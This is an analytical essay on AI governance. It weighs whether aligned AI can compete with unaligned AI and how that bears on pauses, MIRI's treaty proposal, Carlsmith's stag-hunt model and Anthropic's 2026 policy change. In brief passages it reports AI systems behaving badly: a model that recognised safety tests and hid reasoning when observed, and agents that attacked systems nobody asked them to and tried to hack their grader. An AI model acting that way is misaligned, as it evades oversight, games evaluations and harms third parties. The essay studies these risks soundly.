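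Dai's worry about aligned AIs that have to wait for slow humans becomes more serious as AI speeds up. Suppose each round of self-improvement takes 30 days and human review adds three. The aligned AI then improves about 9% more slowly than a rival that skips the review. If AIs come to finish a round in one day and the review still takes three, the aligned AI improves 75% more slowly, which is a larger disadvantage than any in the table above. Some unaligned AIs may have to deliberate too, but a single rival that doesn't is enough to put the aligned AI at this disadvantage.

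In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai made the related argument that people make mistakes and can't follow subtle strategies, so an AI that respects their short-term preferences will do worse than one that optimises for the long run. Christiano replied that the preferences he had in mind were closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "start a car company". He said the AI that people deploy would learn what resources are worth from an even smarter aligned AI, which would have all the knowledge about this that unaligned AIs have. People therefore wouldn't have to understand a strategy for their AI to copy it.

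Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that his AI would be safe, and much more broadly when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano explained that he meant what people would prefer on reflection, including their preference to stay in control, rather than whatever they happen to say at the time. That makes his position consistent, but it depends on the smarter AI being aligned and on its judgement being a good substitute for people's own. If either condition fails, people will have to review the important decisions themselves, which would bring back the three-day delay.

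## Which arguments for coordination need the stronger claim

Christiano wanted aligned AI to be competitive largely because nobody can adopt an uncompetitive method alone. If developers have to give up efficiency to keep an AI under control, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. A careful company loses business to careless ones, and a country that restrains its AI industry may fall behind one that doesn't. To avoid this, careful companies and countries need their rivals to accept the same restrictions. Christiano expected these restrictions to be very difficult to enforce within one country and even harder to enforce between countries.

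He treated the problem as a matter of degree. Society can accept some competitive disadvantage from alignment, but the larger the disadvantage, the harder it is to get everyone to accept it. Research that halves the disadvantage is therefore useful even if aligned AI still isn't competitive.

Even a small delay can create this pressure. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that every week a company waits, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. All the companies may agree that a slowdown would be safer, yet none wants to slow down first. This problem requires only a precaution that takes time and that rivals can skip. It can arise even if an aligned design that nobody has built yet would match the best unaligned one.

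### Never, not yet, or nobody can tell

Someone might want developers to jointly hold back because aligned AI can never compete, because it can't compete yet, or because nobody can tell which systems are aligned. People often fail to distinguish these reasons, but they require different agreements.

If aligned AI can never compete with unaligned AI, it will lose any open contest, however long researchers work beforehand. An agreement would then have to last as long as anyone could build unaligned AI, because ending it would restart a contest that aligned AI would lose. This argument needs the stronger claim to hold for every design of aligned AI that people will ever invent.

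If aligned AI can't compete yet, the agreement only has to last until it can. This argument assumes that powerful unaligned AI will be ready before there is a competitive way to align it, and that more time would help researchers find one. It works best if the durable form of the stronger claim is false, since otherwise no amount of alignment research would make it safe to return to open competition.

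The last argument doesn't depend on aligned AI being at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose an aligned and an unaligned version of a system cost the same, perform equally well and pass the same tests. Aligned AI is then competitive, but a developer may still release the unaligned version by accident. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

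| Reason to coordinate | What has to be true | When the agreement could end |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI can never compete | The stronger claim, for all present and future designs | Not while anyone can build unaligned AI |
| Aligned AI can't compete yet | Unaligned AI will be ready first, and more time would help | When a competitive method is ready |
| Nobody can tell which systems are aligned | Existing tests miss some dangerous systems | When the tests are good enough |

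How long the agreement has to last matters a great deal. In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, but algorithms are much harder to monitor than data centres. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years. For pauses that last decades, he considers the difficulty of policing algorithms a serious problem that could make them unworkable.

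The stronger claim would therefore make coordination more necessary but also less likely to succeed. It would also make a delay harder to justify. A delay postpones whatever good a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could do, such as preventing deaths from disease. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts other threats to civilisation or the deaths of individuals. A year of research could plausibly achieve that if aligned AI can't compete yet. But if it can never compete, there is little reason to expect the risk to fall, so an advocate of restraint would have to defend giving up superintelligence for good.

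### MIRI's treaty proposal

The most restrictive detailed plan comes from MIRI, whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about alignment, so one might expect it to rest on the stronger claim.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and anyone with more computing power than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms. By the figures Scher and colleagues use, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor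 of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit in five years would achieve as much as one 243 times larger does today.

Their reasons are that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, and that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align one. As evidence, they point out that developers still can't stop models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They don't argue that an aligned superintelligence would be weaker or more expensive than an unaligned one.

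The conditions they suggest for lifting the ban include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. Setting these conditions makes sense only if they think alignment is possible.

Scher and colleagues use the argument about unilateral action. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. But these figures compare developers who stop with developers who continue, so they would be the same even if alignment put developers at no disadvantage.

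Competitiveness becomes important again when the ban ends. Another suggested condition is a single, globally monitored project to develop AI. If that project has no rivals, its aligned AI can be slow and expensive. But if the ban gives way to open competition, an alignment method that works perfectly but doubles the price would meet the alignment conditions, and every developer would still have a reason to skip it. So the treaty's advocates can justify starting the ban without the stronger claim, but they need to know whether that claim is true when they decide how to end the ban.

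One objection is that the pause could be short, because AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, since the AI doing the research might be misaligned. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of a pause should be to make room for such research. They disagree about how much time people need and how best to use it, but neither has to assume that aligned AI will always be worse than unaligned AI.

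### Carlsmith's two countries

Carlsmith argues that the race to build AI may be an easier problem than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does. Scher and colleagues describe developers as stuck in a "collective action problem", and cite a model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but not every collective action problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

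In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. One of them believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. The survivors live in a world led by the country that won, or in a world somewhere between those two outcomes if neither rushed.

Carlsmith leaves open how much each outcome is worth. For illustration, suppose that the country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither does, the result is worth 0.75 to those who survive. The country's expected payoffs are then:

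| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

For example, if neither rushes, there is a 90% chance of an outcome worth 0.75, so the expected value is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The country does better by doing what its rival does, whether that is rushing (0.35 against 0.20) or holding back (0.675 against 0.50). If the rival sees its own position the same way, neither has a reason to abandon mutual restraint, but once both are racing, neither has a reason to stop alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for hares if they don't trust each other.

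Trust matters more than enforcement in such a game. With these payoffs, the country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will rush has a reason to rush first.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the country values a world led by its rival at less than about 0.11, which makes its own victory seem at least nine times as good. It also becomes one if mutual restraint lowers the risk too little. If the eventual risk were still 40% when neither rushed, mutual restraint would be worth 0.45, which is better than a race but worse than rushing alone.

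Coordination can also be easier than in a stag hunt. Carlsmith notes that if a second country's rush adds enough to the risk, each country should hold back even if the other doesn't. With these values, that requires a risk of extinction above about 73% when both rush.

There are two reasons to be less hopeful. First, if both countries see the game this way, each believes it is the more careful one, and they can't both be right. Second, a government that sees no risk in AI gains nothing from mutual restraint, so, as Carlsmith points out, it will rush whatever it expects others to do and won't want an agreement.

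Nothing in Carlsmith's example makes aligned AI worse than unaligned AI. Holding back lowers the risk because it gives people time.

### A safe design that usually loses

The game can be extended to include an alignment tax. Again for illustration, suppose the country has a safe design that lowers its own risk of causing extinction from 50% to 10%, but makes it less likely to win against a rival that rushes. Let *q* be its chance of winning with the safe design. The expected payoff is

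0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.7*q*.

Rushing with the ordinary design is worth 0.35, so the safe design is better once *q* is above 0.15/0.7, or about 21%. A design that loses nearly four out of five races is clearly uncompetitive, but a country that believed these figures should still use it, even without an agreement.

If only one country used a safe design, the world would still be in great danger. If that design wins 25% of the time, the total risk of extinction falls only from 55% to 47.5%, because the reckless rival usually wins. If both countries used safe designs, the risk would be 10%. So it can be rational for a country to adopt an uncompetitive design alone, but an agreement for both to use safe designs would reduce the risk much more.

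How much agreement is necessary also depends on how dangerous people think AI is. Suppose two equally skilled developers each choose between a fast design and a safe one that removes four-fifths of the risk. They value winning and losing as before, and they share the same estimate of the fast design's risk. The table shows how high that estimate would have to be before they chose the safe design.

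| Chance that a safe design beats a fast one | Would use the safe design if the rival did too | Would use the safe design whatever the rival did |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | Risk above 2.4% | Risk above 2.5% |
| 40% | Risk above 10% | Risk above 14% |
| 25% | Risk above 20% | Risk above 38% |
| 10% | Risk above 26% | Risk above 71% |

In the row for 25%, developers who put the risk at 50% need no agreement, because each would choose the safe design anyway. Developers who put it at 30% would each choose the safe design if they trusted the other to do the same. Developers who put it at 10% are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both chose the safe design, but each would be tempted to break an agreement to do so, so someone has to enforce it.

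The need for coordination therefore doesn't depend only on whether aligned AI can compete. Developers who put the risk at 1% won't use the safe design without enforcement even when it wins 48% of the time, which most people would call competitive. The table also supports Christiano's view that the safe design's disadvantage matters by degrees. The worse the design performs, the larger the risk developers must believe in before they will use it voluntarily.

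This model describes one race with one winner, but real contests may have many competitors and no clear end. It also assumes the developers agree about the risk, which they currently don't.

### What people assumed in 2026

The main proposals and decisions of 2026 rely on competitive pressure, lack of time or lack of good tests. Hardly any need the stronger claim.

#### Anthropic's change of policy

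Anthropic had committed in its earlier safety policies to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 the company dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Its reasoning is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

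This is Christiano's argument about unilateral action with the added assumption that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than with whoever would take its place. The country in Carlsmith's example similarly assumes that its own victory carries a 50% risk and its rival's 60%. Every developer can believe that it is safer than its replacement would be. If Anthropic is wrong about this, the case for staying in the race is much weaker.

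Anthropic (2026), a post explaining the change, reports that the company's existing safeguards came at a reasonable cost but that stronger ones may be impossible without collective action. Its example is protection against theft by the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report describes as "currently not possible". This security problem would be just as hard if every model were perfectly aligned.

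Some of the new commitments suit a stag hunt. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, it will match or exceed their standard and delay its own models until it does. It will also delay while it has a clear lead. OpenAI's rules can have the opposite effect. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 the company allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Conditional rules like these can make companies more careful or less careful, depending on what each thinks the others are doing.

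The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. This criticism has some force even if one accepts the argument about competition. In a stag hunt, each side needs to know what the other will do, and a rival can see whether a company keeps a firm promise much more easily than whether it has judged the risks and benefits honestly.

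#### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development.

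The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, so people with quite different views could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed because the letter helps make it common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, that knowledge is valuable in itself. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably.

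#### Amodei's plan and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people need more time. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026, he thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because current models provide a lot of evidence about what goes wrong.

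In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes people can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He hopes that rivals will copy good practices and that laws will require them to, and he denies that his strategy is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes one of his proposals, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more capable model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. If everyone waits equally long, nobody falls behind. But suppose a generation normally takes 180 days and a developer makes no progress during a 90-day wait. A rival not covered by the law then completes three generations in the time it takes the developer to complete two. The actual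 gap would be smaller because the developer could continue with its older models, but a company that waited alone could still fall seriously behind.

Amodei's mention of authoritarian states makes it hard to tell how much of his opposition to a pause depends on competition. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. An opponent of a pause who answers yes objects only because others might not join. One who answers no thinks the benefits of continuing outweigh the risks even without rivals, so better enforcement wouldn't change their mind.

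Other critics want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Casar's slogan would still allow a superintelligence that people can control, so a permanent ban on all superintelligence goes further. If supporters justify that ban by saying that people can never control a superintelligence, they rely on something like the stronger claim, because if no superintelligence can be aligned, no aligned AI can match one. They could avoid relying on that claim by arguing that even a controllable superintelligence would give its owners too much power.

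Critics on the other side fear that the restrictions will go too far. In *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity worries about policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect. The post also supports laws to keep humans in control of AI companies and of the development of new models, so the disagreement is about how much to restrict.

Christiano now also thinks developers should probably slow down, because nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes to work. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He still leads ARC, which is looking for an alignment method that would work if today's methods fail completely. These positions are consistent, because someone can think that competitive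 alignment is possible but won't be ready in time.

### What would persuade a doubter

Suppose someone proved that nobody can align agents trained by trial and error on very long tasks. A doubter could accept the proof and reply that developers will find another design, which was Dai's objection to Christiano. Evidence that every alternative is far less competitive would answer this reply, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks AI isn't dangerous enough to justify coordination, or who expects other countries to cheat.

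Some of the people who matter most have objections of the latter kind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Neither objection depends on whether someone can align a particular design. A result about alignment might change Trump's view if it made winning look dangerous, but Xi would also need reassurance that a slowdown wouldn't lock in an American lead.

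Anthropic planned to use tests of dangerous capabilities to convince other companies and governments to act, but the results were ambiguous and less persuasive than it had hoped. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. The results of a longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't make a strong case to outsiders while it was uncertain itself.

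Amodei says two developments changed his mind, neither of them a proof. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over much of the internet. He doesn't dismiss the incident as one company's mistake, because similar but less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

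That repetition makes the incidents more useful than a proof about one design. When different companies' systems fail in similar ways, the cause is more likely to be something that all current methods share. The incidents are evidence that nobody has fixed the problem yet, which is enough for an argument that developers need more time. They don't show that no aligned design could compete, because companies may still be able to fix the problem.

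A doubter who waits for worse incidents to settle the matter risks getting conclusive evidence too late to use it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. It may also be impossible to know when this has happened.

Asking doubters to help prepare for a slowdown is therefore easier than asking them to agree that one is necessary. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take this approach. They are uncertain whether automated AI research will be as dangerous as the companies fear, so they look for policies that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated but would make a slowdown possible if they don't.

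Making safe AI more competitive might persuade even more people. In the table above, a developer whose safe design wins 25% of the time has to believe that the risk is above 38% before using it alone. If better research raises that chance to 48%, believing in a 2.5% risk is enough. Few doubters would accept 38%, but many might accept 2.5%, so a safe design that is almost as competitive as an unsafe one could win over people whom no proof about the unsafe one would persuade.
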